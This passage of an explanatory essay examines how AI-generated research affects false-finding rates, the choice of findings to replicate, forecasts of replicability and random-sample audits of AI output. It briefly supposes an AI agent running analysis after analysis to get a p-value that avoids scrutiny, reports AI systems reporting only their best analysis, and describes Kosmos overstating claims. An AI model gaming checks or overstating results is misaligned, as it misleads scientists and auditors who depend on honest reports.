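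*N* cancels out, so testing more hypotheses does not in itself make the average finding less reliable. Ioannidis shows that a finding is more likely true than false if the power, multiplied by the ratio of true to false hypotheses, exceeds the significance threshold. With 80% power and a 5% threshold, this requires a prior above about 6%. In the ranked-molecule example, a positive result would be right about 90% of the time for one of the top ten, compared with 46% for a candidate from the unranked list. For one of the bottom 90, it would be right only about 21% of the time, which is another reason not to test them.

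The table applies the formula to a field before and after AI, with a power of 80% and a threshold of 5% throughout. The last column assumes laboratories can run 125 replications a year.

| Situation | Hypotheses tested | True hypotheses | True findings | False findings | False share of findings | Share of findings replicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10,000 | 10% | 800 | 450 | 36% | 10% |
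| More and better hypotheses | 100,000 | 30% | 24,000 | 3,500 | 13% | 0.5% |
| More of the same quality | 100,000 | 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 36% | 1% |
| More but worse | 100,000 | 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 86% | 2% |
| Better, with no more tests | 10,000 | 30% | 2,400 | 350 | 13% | 5% |

With more and better hypotheses, the number of true findings rises thirtyfold and the share of findings that are false falls from 36% to 13%. But the number of false findings still rises nearly eightfold, and the share of all findings that anyone replicates drops from 10% to under 0.5%.

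Which of them is right depends on how people use findings. If a doctor acts on ten new findings a year, about four would have been false before AI and one or two would be false afterwards, so the literature has improved for that doctor. But if every finding leads to a follow-up project, the number of projects built on false findings rises from 450 to 3,500. The field could still benefit overall, since far more projects would build on true findings. Harm to patients from a false finding is harder to offset, because true findings about other diseases don't help those patients.

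The share of findings replicated is a poor measure of harm on its own. It is lowest in the second row, where findings are most reliable, and four times as high in the fourth row, where 86% are false. Whether AI raises or lowers the prior matters much more, and the evidence on that is mixed so far.

The middle three rows also require ten times as many first tests. That is realistic where a test means running a program or searching an existing health dataset, but not where it means growing cells or treating patients. In those fields, the last row is more relevant. If AI improves the hypotheses but laboratories test no more of them than before, the number of false findings falls and a long list of untested ideas builds up.

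These figures all assume honest and careful analysis. Ioannidis adds a term for bias, the share of would-be negative analyses that researchers report as positive. With a bias of 10%, the false share in the second row rises from 13% to 29%, and the number of false findings from 3,500 to about 10,150. An AI system that tries many analyses and reports the best one could therefore undo much of the benefit of better hypotheses.

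Goodman and Greenland (2007) criticised this reasoning in *Problems in the Analysis*. They agreed that more claims are false than many people suspect, but objected that the model greatly understates how much evidence a study can provide. Ioannidis replied that the formula works with any threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. The table describes the average finding, so a reader can have more confidence in one with a p-value of 0.0001. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* addresses another problem, which is that the model sorts hypotheses into true and false when many effects are real but tiny. The table is a good guide to how the prior and the number of tests interact, but not to how many findings in any actual field are false.

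### What scarce checking does to the checks

When checking is scarce, passing a check can also become less informative. Bańka and Jarosław A. (2026) study reviewers who approve a whole document after checking only a few of its claims, in *More Claims, Less Evidence*. Suppose a report contains 20 claims, two of them false, and a reviewer checks five at random. The reviewer misses both errors 55% of the time. If an AI system expands the report to 200 claims, two of them still false, a reviewer who checks five misses both errors 95% of the time. The longer report has a lower error rate, but passing the check is now almost no evidence that it is free of errors. Bańka and Jarosław A. found the same pattern in experiments with two datasets of factual claims.

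You and colleagues also expect a shortage of checking to change how researchers behave. In their model, a researcher divides effort between making a claim true and making it look good. Looking good helps only when nobody checks, so its value is the share of claims that go unchecked multiplied by how easy it is to make a claim look good. If this value exceeds the benefit of even the first hour of careful work, a researcher who cares only about getting claims accepted puts no effort into making them true. You and colleagues consider this outcome inevitable if AI output keeps rising exponentially and checking capacity stays the same.

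That conclusion is too strong, at least for replication. Laboratories already replicate so few findings that replicating even fewer would barely increase the temptation to be careless, and many scientists are careful anyway. The model also leaves out other motives, such as wanting to be right, and nobody has tested it on real researchers. The greater risk is that AI makes it much easier to produce work that looks careful.

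Failed replications also become harder to interpret as hypotheses improve. Suppose the laboratories in the table choose their 125 replications at random, with the same 80% power. Before AI, as in the earlier example of 125 drugs, about 59 replications fail, and 43 of those involve false findings. With more and better hypotheses, only about 37 fail, and 15 of those involve false findings. The other 22, a majority, involve true findings whose effects the replications missed by chance. The same amount of work therefore exposes about a third as many false findings, out of a much larger total. Larger replications would miss fewer true effects, but each would use more of the scarce capacity.

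## Choosing which findings to replicate

Laboratories that can run only 125 replications a year can start with those that would do the most good. Funders already make such choices. In 2016 the Dutch science funder NWO set aside €3 million for replications. Each year it could pay for only about 10% of the proposals, although many had received high marks from reviewers.

### What a replication is worth

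Isager, van Aert and colleagues (2021), who give this example in *Deciding What to Replicate*, treat the choice as a decision problem. They describe each claim by two numbers. Its value is how much it matters to know whether the claim is true. Its uncertainty runs from 0, when scientists are sure that the claim is true or sure that it is false, to 1, when they think both equally likely. If *p* is the estimated probability that the claim will hold up, one formula they suggest is:

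uncertainty = 1 − 2 × |0.5 − *p*|

A claim with a 50% chance scores 1, and a claim with a 90% or a 10% chance scores 0.2.

In the model, a claim's usefulness is its value multiplied by (1 − uncertainty), because people can do little with a claim they can't trust. A perfect replication would remove the uncertainty and raise the usefulness to the full value. The possible gain is the replication value:

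replication value = value × uncertainty

By this measure, another replication of the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour, would have little value. Hundreds of psychology classes reproduce it every year, so hardly any uncertainty is left.

In practice, the choice also depends on cost and on how much a particular replication would reduce the uncertainty, since real studies always leave some doubt. Suppose a test costs $53,000, about what the cancer biology project spent per paper, and a laboratory is choosing between two claims.

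| | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the claim is wrong | 50% | 5% |
| Loss if people rely on it and it is wrong | $1 million | $5 million |
| Uncertainty | 1 | 0.1 |
| Replication value | 1 million | 0.5 million |
| Expected loss without a test | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected loss per dollar spent on testing | $9.40 | $4.70 |

Claim A ranks first for replication, even though five times as much depends on claim B. If the tests were perfect, replicating both claims would be worth the money.

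With an ordinary test, claim B looks like a much worse candidate for replication. Suppose that the test has 80% power and a 5% threshold, and that abandoning a true claim does as much harm as relying on a false one. If claim A fails, the chance that it is wrong rises from 50% to 83%, and people should stop relying on it. If claim B fails, the chance rises from 5% to only 20%, so people should go on relying on it and the test would not change their decision. A single test of claim B can affect the decision only if the test's power is above 95%, which takes at least two-thirds more participants. But if claim B were about the safety of a drug, a 20% chance of harm might be reason enough to stop using it.

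Many cheap tests can be a better use of the money than either. At the Brazilian project's cost of about $2,100 per valid replication, $53,000 pays for 25 tests. If each claim tested had a 50% chance of being wrong and $50,000 at stake, the expected losses would total $625,000, more than the expected loss from claim A.

The formula gives the same low score to a claim that is 90% likely to be wrong and one that is 90% likely to be right, because scientists already know roughly what to think of both. That makes sense only if the people who use the claim know it too. If doctors keep prescribing a drug that most experts consider useless, a large replication that conclusively fails could be very valuable.

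Isager and colleagues caution that the model ranks claims against one another but doesn't show whether a replication would be more useful than a new study. It also can't make up for bad design in the original experiment. They recommend using a formula to draw up a shortlist and then having someone read the papers.

### Rules for choosing

Isager went through 85 published replications to see how scientists choose what to replicate. Of the 68 that gave a reason, 52 mentioned the importance of the topic and 51 mentioned doubt about the finding. Sixteen mentioned the replicators' own research interests and four mentioned cost, though Isager and colleagues suspect that feasibility mattered in all of them. Some psychologists think interest is reason enough, as it is for original research, and that replication needs no special rules. But journals reward replications less than new work, so a scientist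 has more reason to attempt one if editors have already agreed it would be valuable.

Most of the simple rules measure either the stakes or the doubt and ignore the other.

| Replicate first | What the rule captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The most cited | attention from other scientists | doubt, and whether the citing work depends on the finding |
| The most surprising | doubt | whether anyone would be harmed |
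| The most relied upon | damage to later work | doubt, and new findings that people have yet to use |
| The costliest if wrong | the stakes | doubt |
| The cheapest to test | the number of tests a budget allows | stakes and doubt |

Citations are a popular way to choose which findings to replicate because they are easy to count. Makel and colleagues, who searched a century of psychology journals for replications, suggested that any study with 100 citations should have at least one replication. But FORRT's *Choosing the Target Study*, a chapter of a guide for replicators, warns that scientists also cite studies as bad examples. Hundreds of later papers can also cite a study in their introductions without depending on it.

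It is reasonable to doubt surprising findings. *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* reports on 233 people without a PhD in psychology who predicted whether 27 prominent findings would replicate, mostly by judging how plausible they seemed. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% of the time when they also knew how strong the original evidence was. Plausibility helps because it is a rough guide to the prior, the probability that a claim is true before it is tested. With 80% power and a 5% threshold, a claim with a prior of about 6% is only about 50% likely to be true after one positive study, and a replication can resolve the most uncertainty at that level. Replicating a surprising claim is still a poor use of a laboratory's time if nobody would ever act on it.

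In October 2026, Heidari and Mohseni proposed in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that priority should depend on stakes. Their rule favors findings whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse, that many other findings depend on, or that bear on people's decisions about what science is for. They wrote it mainly for working out why an AI-generated result holds after someone has confirmed it, but they also ask funders to follow it when paying for replications of results found by AI.

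The rule doesn't account for how likely a finding is to be wrong, so it would put claim B ahead of claim A. That is a disadvantage where good estimates of that likelihood exist, but for new AI output they often don't. It may be easier to work out what depends on a finding than how likely it is to be true. Heidari and Mohseni also want papers to declare when an argument rests on a finding that nobody can explain. These declarations would make it much easier to see which findings the most later work depends on. The US National Institutes of Health plans something similar on a smaller scale, with grants to replicate key ideas in different fields.

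### Waiting to see what attracts interest

A field could also publish everything and replicate only the findings that other scientists turn out to care about. The psychologists Stephan Lewandowsky and Klaus Oberauer simulated this policy in 2020, and Lewandowsky summarises the result in *Solving the replication crisis by replicating less*.

In the simulation, scientists run 100 experiments, each testing an effect picked at random from 100 possible ones, of which nine are real. With 80% power and a 5% significance threshold, this gives about 12 significant results on average, roughly seven true and five false. Under the first policy, teams repeat every significant result themselves and publish only those that succeed again. Under the second, they publish every significant result at once, and the community repeats the interesting ones. Interest is measured by citations, which the simulation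 assigns at random to match the distribution for 1,665 real psychology articles from 2014. To count as interesting, a finding generally needs about 23 citations, which puts it in the top tenth.

Both policies produced the same number of true and interesting discoveries. Replicating before publication took about ten more experiments, or roughly 10% of the total effort, because most of the replicated findings interested nobody. When a good theory pointed the scientists towards real effects, they had more significant results to replicate, and the extra effort rose to nearly 40%.

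The result follows almost directly from the assumption that scientists care about some findings much more than others. If all findings were equally interesting, the community would repeat all of them and the saving would disappear. The simulation also assumes that a false finding does no harm if few people cite it. Many false findings would remain, since about 39% of the findings that nobody repeats are false.

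Replication Index's *Robust Science with Low Replicability?* (2020) calls the conclusion surprising for a field such as social psychology, where only about 25% of findings had replicated. In the simulated literature, by contrast, about half of the significant results would replicate. In another version of the simulation, Lewandowsky and Oberauer raised the false-positive rate to 20% to imitate careless or selective analysis. The saving remained, but more false effects replicated.

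The best argument for replicating findings before publishing them is that a false finding can do damage before anyone repeats it. Suppose each replication costs $53,000. For every 100 findings, replicating only the interesting tenth after publication saves 90 replications, or about $4.8 million, but puts about four false but interesting findings into circulation until someone tests them. This policy saves money overall unless each of those four does more than about $1.2 million of damage in the meantime. At $2,100 per replication, the limit falls to under $50,000. So replicating first makes most sense when a replication is cheap or when people will act on the finding straight away. In human genetics, a team that links a gene variant to a disease is generally expected to confirm the link in a second group of people before publishing.

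Another drawback of replicating first is that the original team usually does the work. Lewandowsky and Oberauer surveyed 102 people at a symposium on replication, and 87% thought a replication was more informative when a different laboratory did it. To limit the damage from publishing early, they suggest a provisional period of, for example, a year, during which nobody may cite the finding or report it in the media. If another team replicates it successfully, its members would become co-authors of the final version.

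Faster output makes both policies harder to carry out. In the earlier example, 125 replications a year covered the top tenth of findings before AI. With more and better hypotheses, there are 27,500 findings a year. Repeating the top tenth would take 2,750 replications, 22 times what the laboratories can do.

### Forecasts by people

Ranking by doubt would be much easier if someone could tell with little effort which findings are likely to fail, and scientists have some ability to do this. In a prediction market, they trade shares that pay $1 if a finding replicates, so a price of 70 cents implies a 70% chance. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled forecasts for 103 findings from four earlier projects. The markets were right 73% of the time, and simple surveys did almost as well. *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences*, which covers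 the same data, reports that forecasters were too optimistic by about ten percentage points.

*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) used a market to choose which experiments to replicate. The 162 traders knew that the researchers would repeat 26 of the 41 experiments: the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random. Of the 12 highest-priced, 83% replicated, compared with 33% of the 12 lowest-priced. The groups are small, but this is the most direct evidence that forecasts can guide the choice of what to test.

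SCORE tried two ways of having people predict whether findings would replicate, using about 3,000 papers. Replication Markets used surveys and prediction markets. In the repliCATS project, small groups held structured discussions of each claim, and the organisers combined the members' estimates mathematically. The Center for Open Science reports success rates of 76% and 78% for the best-performing measures of the two methods.

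Those figures somewhat overstate accuracy, because each comes from the best of several methods for turning judgements into a forecast. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports a median accuracy across these methods of 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS. Both projects' results rest on just 37 replications, so a measured accuracy of 76% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 60% to 87%. Both also had a median AUC of 0.76, meaning that their forecasts would rank a randomly chosen claim that replicated above one that didn't about 76% of the time.

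Predicting which findings will replicate may not require expertise. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science*, a 2025 study of claims in COVID-19 preprints, beginners and experienced judges both did somewhat better than chance. But people still have to read each paper. If five people each spent half an hour on every one of 27,500 findings, the work would take about 69,000 hours, or more than 30 years for one full-time employee.

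### Forecasts by machines

Automated forecasts would remove that cost, and early results were promising. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019), Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues trained statistical models on four replication projects. The models correctly predicted 71% of outcomes in a new set of studies, about as well as a prediction market.

Much of this success may come from a simple signal, the p-value. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) finds that trusting only findings with a p-value below 0.005 works nearly as well as a prediction market. It adds that all these methods often fail, so they can't replace actual replications.

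Later work found weaknesses in more ambitious models. Youyou and colleagues trained one on the text of 388 replicated studies and used it to score more than 14,000 psychology papers. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* reports that some papers appeared more than once in the training data, which can make a model look better than it is if the same paper appears in both training and testing. The scores also varied with features such as writing style, which do not affect whether a finding replicates. AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* had already argued against using such models to decide which studies to repeat.

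SCORE's three automated systems did worse than its human forecasters. One ran a prediction market with only software traders. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* explains that the developers designed the systems to predict human experts' judgements, partly because there were few replication outcomes to learn from. The systems predicted those judgements moderately well but couldn't distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

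Newer systems perform better. In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a competition in which teams could use language models, AI agents or any other automated method to forecast whether claims would replicate. The competition grades forecasts by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the claim replicates and 0.49 if it fails, while answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

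| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate, top-rated fifth | Replication rate, bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | only 4 points higher than the bottom fifth | about 50% |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

*Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that median accuracy rose from 51% in the first round to 63% in the second. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* suggests that a practical tool would need to score consistently below 0.20.

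These forecasts can already help laboratories find errors more efficiently. In the third round, 54% of all claims failed to replicate, compared with 71% of those in the bottom-rated fifth. A laboratory that tested only the bottom fifth would therefore find about 30% more failures than one that ran the same number of tests on claims chosen at random.

Forecasts help much less with ranking findings by replication value. In the second round, they centred on about 0.6 for claims that replicated and 0.5 for claims that failed. Isager's formula turns these into uncertainties of 0.8 and 1, a small difference when the stakes of two findings can differ a thousandfold. Until forecasts become sharper, stakes and cost should mostly determine the order.

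Average accuracy can also mislead when a laboratory can test only a few claims. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) address this problem for untested hypotheses in *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring*. They score a selection method separately at each budget, with penalties for picking bad candidates and for passing over too many. A laboratory that can repeat only 125 of 27,500 findings likewise needs to know how good the first 125 choices are.

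### Language models as forecasters

Researchers have also tested language models on this task, but the results are hard to interpret. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had four models play the participants in 14 behavioural studies and checked whether the simulated answers supported the original findings. The models scored between 55% and 77% on F1, a measure that combines the share of cases a method catches with the share of its positive calls that are correct. But nine of the 14 studies had replicated, so predicting that all 14 would replicate would give an F1 of 78% for identifying the successes. The models were also small or are now old.

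*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 economics experiments. The models were less accurate on topics such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. They were predicting the results of the original experiments rather than those of replications. Because the experiments came from well-known published papers, their results might have been in the models' training data.

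*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) took more care to avoid testing models on results they had already seen. The researchers gave models without internet access the registrations and analysis plans behind 39 papers, and left out papers whose results had been public too early. The models did recall results from some of the excluded papers, so the risk is real. The forecasts for the remaining papers were accurate enough to suggest that they could improve decisions, though the researchers can't fully rule out that the models had seen some of the results.

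Combining people and algorithms may be the best way to estimate replicability for now. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) found that markets in which people traded alongside algorithms mostly matched or beat markets of algorithms alone.

### How triage can fail

All these forecasts concern research done by people, mostly in the social sciences, and they may not carry over to findings from AI systems. The third round of the competition gives some warning of this, because it used claims from research on health behaviour, whereas the first two rounds used claims from SCORE. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that the claims with the highest scores replicated much less often than forecast. It suggests that teams may have expected a replication rate of around 55%,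 as in the previous round, but the actual rate was 46%. With only 41 claims, chance could also have played a part.

A bigger change in the quality of findings would cause bigger forecasting errors. Suppose a model is accurate for a literature in which half of the findings replicate, and it gives a new finding a 70% chance of replicating. If AI produces so many worse hypotheses that only about 15% of findings in the field would replicate, the same evidence justifies a forecast of only about 30%. Detecting this change and correcting for it would require replications of the new findings.

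Some of the signals may disappear. *The Language of Non Replicable Research* (2024) found that wording helps predict whether a study will replicate, possibly because authors with weak results try harder to persuade. If a language model writes every paper, wording will reveal much less about the author. Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex prose is already no longer a good sign in AI-assisted papers.

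Authors can also deliberately adapt to the criteria once they know them. Isager and colleagues point out that a team that wants funding for a particular replication could make the original paper seem more important by linking to it from blogs and social media. If laboratories trusted any finding with a p-value below 0.005, authors who wanted to avoid a replication could have an AI agent keep trying analyses until it got one. The agent would have a 50% chance of success with 138 independent analyses of pure noise, which might take an afternoon. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that agents can produce large numbers of plausible positive results suited to publication rather than truth, and recommends experiments designed to disprove the hypothesis.

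Even if laboratories rank findings perfectly by importance, most of the expected loss can come from findings they don't replicate. Suppose they replicate the 125 most important of the 27,500 findings. Each of these has $1 million at stake, and each of the others has only $20,000. If 13% are false in both groups, the expected loss is about $16 million for the top 125 and $71 million for the rest. Yet none of the rest is worth testing by itself, because a test costs $53,000 and the expected loss from each finding is only $2,600.

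The 13% is also a guess unless somebody tests some of those findings. Replications of famous, doubtful or important claims are a biased sample, so researchers can't use them to estimate the figure for the rest, and forecasting models trained only on them will have the same problem. Isager and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not suited to estimating how reliable a whole literature is, which requires choosing studies at random.

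## Checking a random sample

To estimate what share of a field's findings are false, auditors have to check findings that weren't chosen for being famous, doubtful or important. In a sampled audit, they draw results at random from a complete list, check each one, and use the share that fail as an estimate for the whole list. The check can be a reproduction, a robustness check or a replication, but the estimate covers only the faults that the check can find.

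### What 100 checks can show

Suppose auditors draw 100 findings at random and 20 fail. The best estimate is that 20% of the whole list would fail, but another draw might have given 16 or 25 failures. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share that fail and *n* is the number of checks. Here it is 4 percentage points. A range of about two standard errors either side of the estimate contains the true rate in roughly 95% of audits. A slightly more exact method gives a range of 13% to 29% for this sample.

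If none of the 100 findings fails, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is clearly too low. A better method is to work out how high the true failure rate could be before a sample with no failures became unlikely. If 3% of the list would fail, each draw has a 97% chance of passing, and all 100 pass only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). So the true rate is probably no higher than 3%.

| Checks | True rate if 20% fail | True rate if none fail |
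|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% to 51% | at most 26% |
| 100 | 13% to 29% | at most 3% |
| 1,000 | 18% to 23% | at most 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 19% to 21% | at most 0.03% |

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many checks, but the length of the list hardly matters. With 100 checks and a 20% failure rate, the margin of error is 7.8 percentage points for a list of a million findings and 7.4 for a list of a thousand. AI could therefore multiply a field's output a thousandfold without making its error rate much harder to estimate.

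Even ten checks can be informative if they all give the same result. Cheetham and Seshadri, chemists who doubted the value of GNoME's predicted crystals, first looked through 250 entries in one of its databases for obvious problems. Because that check could not support a general estimate, they also drew ten structures at random from the 384,870 in the larger database. All ten closely resembled known compounds. If fewer than about 74% of the structures in that database did, a random sample of ten would consist entirely of such structures less than 5% of the time.

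Comparing two groups takes more checks. If 20% of human findings and 30% of AI findings were false, auditors would need to check about 290 findings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

An audit also misses almost all of the errors. If 20% of a million findings are wrong, 100 checks will find about 20 of the 200,000 errors. People then know how far to trust a typical finding, but not which findings to avoid.

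### Dividing the sample

A simple random sample can miss a small but important group. Suppose doctors are likely to act on 100 of 10,000 findings. A sample of 100 would include one of these on average, but would include none more than a third of the time.

Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the list into groups, or strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. The groups could be fields, levels of risk or the AI systems that produced the findings. In the example, auditors could check 50 of the findings that doctors will use and 50 of the rest. If 10 of the first 50 and 5 of the other 50 fail, the failure rate in the combined sample is 15%, but this is too high for the whole list because the findings that doctors will use are half the sample and only 1% of the list. Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of the list gives 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 10%, or 10.1%.

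*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a study of how people can audit AI output, warns that dividing checks equally among groups of results can neglect the groups that contain most of the output. Neyman allocation gives the most precise overall estimate. It assigns checks in proportion to each group's size multiplied by how much its results vary. If 8,000 results have a 10% error rate and 2,000 have a 40% error rate, it assigns about 71 of 100 checks to the larger group and 29 to the smaller, whereas a split by size alone would assign 80 and 20. Auditors don't know the error rates beforehand, so *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing the tests that developers use to score AI models, recommends setting the split from a pilot study and not changing it in response to the final results.

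The gain in precision is usually small. In this example, Neyman allocation narrows the margin of error from 6.8 to 6.6 percentage points. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that when people check part of an AI judge's work, varying the sampling rate between groups saves at most 12.9% of the human reviews, even when the judge is far more reliable in one group than in the other. The better reason to stratify is to get a separate error rate for each group that matters.

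*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an AI system that answered questions about European heart-disease guidelines while another model checked each claim in the answers. The checker accepted 14,274 claims. A stronger model then reviewed 300 of these and disputed 11. A clinician who could not see either model's verdict examined all 11 disputed claims and a random 89 of the others.

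Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong, compared with two of the other 89. After weighting, the estimated error rate was 3.2%, with a range of 0.7% to 6.7%. That implies the checker had accepted about 450 wrong claims, of which the clinician had found five. All five were near misses, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats a minute where the guideline gives 170. The disputed claims were wrong about twelve times as often as the others, so disagreement between models may be an easy way to choose which claims people should check.

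### Auditing one system

An audit of a human literature measures the average error rate across thousands of laboratories, which may be a poor guide to the rate at any particular one. An AI system is more uniform. If many people run the same version on the same kind of task with similar instructions, all the results come from one process, and an error rate estimated from 100 random checks should also hold for the next 100,000 results. The system is also likely to repeat its errors, so when an auditor finds that it mislabeled samples in one analysis, its developer can search for the same mistake in all the others.

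The estimate stops being reliable when the version, the task or the prompting changes. Suppose a developer releases six versions a year and scientists use each for ten kinds of task. Running 100 checks on every combination would take 6,000 checks a year. That is manageable if each check is a reproduction that takes minutes of computing, but at the Brazilian project's cost per valid replication, the checks would cost about $12.6 million a year.

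The published evaluation of Kosmos, an AI system that analyses a dataset and writes up its discoveries, comes close to an audit of this kind. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to mark each as supported or refuted. For statements based on data, the scientists ran their own analysis and judged whether it supported the central idea, even if the numbers differed. For statements about the literature, they searched for papers that supported or contradicted them. For interpretations, they did no analysis and judged only whether the statement was a reasonable inference from the results in the report.

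The scientists judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. The counts below follow from the published percentages, and the ranges allow only for chance.

| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71% to 86% |

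The low score for interpretation is based on only 19 statements, but it fits other evidence. Mitchener and colleagues say that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims and to confuse statistical significance with scientific value. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), people checked AI-written papers by hand and, in four of them, found one error among 559 numbers and five among 150 sentences that made claims. The typical error was a claim that covered more methods or settings than the study had tried.

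An accuracy of 79.4% is a problem for someone who wants to use a whole report, because each discovery that Kosmos describes contains about 25 claims, and on average about five would be wrong. The discovery could still be right, depending on which claims are wrong.

The choice of sample is the evaluation's main weakness. The instructions to the scientists describe the statements as a random sample, but Kosmos's developers chose the three reports, which they call representative. If the reports came from runs that went unusually well, 79.4% is too high. Even if the choice was fair, three is very few. Statements in the same report share a dataset and a line of reasoning, so they may tend to be right or wrong together. A correlation of only 0.1 would make the 102 statements equivalent to about 24 independent ones and widen the range to roughly 60% to 91%. The developers also clarified some statements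 that the scientists had been unsure about, help an ordinary reader would not have, and asked for a definite verdict.

The result may not extend to other uses of Kosmos either. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that separate runs may produce different discoveries and that the wording of the objective affects the direction of the research. They got the best results from carefully prepared data. In a better audit, an outside group would draw a random sample from all the reports that users had generated with one version.

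What auditors test for matters as much as the sample they choose. *When AI Does Science* tests three Kosmos hypotheses in radiation biology against chance. One hypothesis was that the activity of five DNA damage response genes predicts how strongly cells react to radiation. About 76% of randomly chosen sets of five genes showed a correlation at least as strong. An analyst who only recalculated the correlation could have marked it as reproducible without noticing that most random sets did as well. One clear failure in three is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 6% to 79%, so the test is more useful as a model for auditors than as an estimate of that rate.

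### When the checks go wrong

If the checks are unreliable, the failure rate in an audit is not the error rate. In the earlier example of a field with more and better hypotheses, laboratories replicated 125 random findings and 37 failed, or about 30%. But a replication with 80% power fails for 20% of true findings, and one with a 5% threshold fails for 95% of false ones. If *f* is the share of findings that are false, the expected failure rate is:

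0.95 × *f* + 0.20 × (1 − *f*)

Setting this equal to 37/125 gives an *f* of about 13%, the correct answer in the example. The range is wide, from about 3% to 24%, and the estimate depends on knowing the power. If the replications actually had a power of 70%, laboratories would see about 37 failures even if every finding were true.

AI checkers are cheap enough to run on every result, but they can badly distort the estimate. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites experiments in which AI reviewers caught almost all the flaws researchers had planted in statistical analyses, but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct analyses. If 100 of 1,000 analyses were flawed, such a reviewer would flag about 250 to 550. In the cardiology study, fewer than half of the 606 flags marked real errors, and the system's corrections sometimes turned a true claim into a false one. *Autonomous Research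 Agents* cites a test in which AI judges were right less than 55% of the time.

Auditors can correct for the AI's errors by having people check a random sample of its verdicts, including the results it passed. They can then estimate how often it passes bad results and rejects good ones, and use those rates in the same kind of formula. These reviewers need to work from the original evidence. The automated auditor in *ScientistCrew* missed overbroad sentences because it compared them with a list of claims that were already too broad.

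A random sample also becomes less random when auditors can't check all of it. Suppose they draw 100 findings, can check only 60, and 12 of those fail. The failure rate among the 60 is 20%, but the rate for all 100 could be from 12% to 52%, depending on the other 40. SCORE had this problem because its teams drew claims at random but completed only the feasible replications. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* gives a range of 49.2% to 60.9% for the share of claims that replicated. That range allows for chance but not for this selection.

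AI systems that keep poor records make the problem worse. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), the first audit could not verify 42% to 59% of the records from several AI scientists, compared with 7% for the best system. An AI model with web access later re-examined 172 of the unverifiable records from the weaker systems. It found support for 113, labeled 34 as having drifted from their evidence and left 25 unresolved. Dropping all 172 would have hidden those 34 problems, while counting them all as errors would have overstated the systems' error rates. The new labels could be wrong too, since people who reviewed 20 selected records from the project kept the automated label for only 14.

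Rare but grave errors are the hardest to detect by sampling. If one finding in 1,000 would lead doctors to harm patients, a random audit of 100 findings will miss all such errors about 90% of the time. Auditors would need to check about 3,000 findings for a 95% chance of catching one. When a single error could do that much harm, it is safer to check every result of that kind and sample only the rest. This is practical when there are few such results. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports assessments of every chapter in a collection of proofs, which left no confirmed serious error in a principal result.

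### Audits as a deterrent

Random audits could also improve findings that nobody checks, if the prospect of an audit makes scientists more careful. Tax authorities already rely on this effect, as do police forces that test drivers for alcohol.

A researcher has no incentive to cut corners on a paper if the chance of an audit multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain. Suppose the gain is worth $10,000 and auditors check 2% of papers. The penalty then has to be as bad for the researcher as losing more than $500,000, which might mean losing a job or years of grants.

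Auditors' mistakes weaken the deterrent. If auditors recognise careless work only half the time, the penalty has to double to $1 million. If they also condemn 20% of careful papers, care reduces the chance of punishment in an audit by only 30 percentage points, from 50% to 20%. The penalty must then rise to about $1.7 million, and many careful researchers would incur it.

*Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) simulates how audits might affect a whole field. It adapts an earlier model by Smaldino and McElreath in which 100 laboratories compete, each with an effort level from 1 to 100. Less effort leaves time to test more hypotheses but raises the chance that a false hypothesis looks true, from 5% at the starting effort of 75 to 67% at the minimum. One hypothesis in ten is true.

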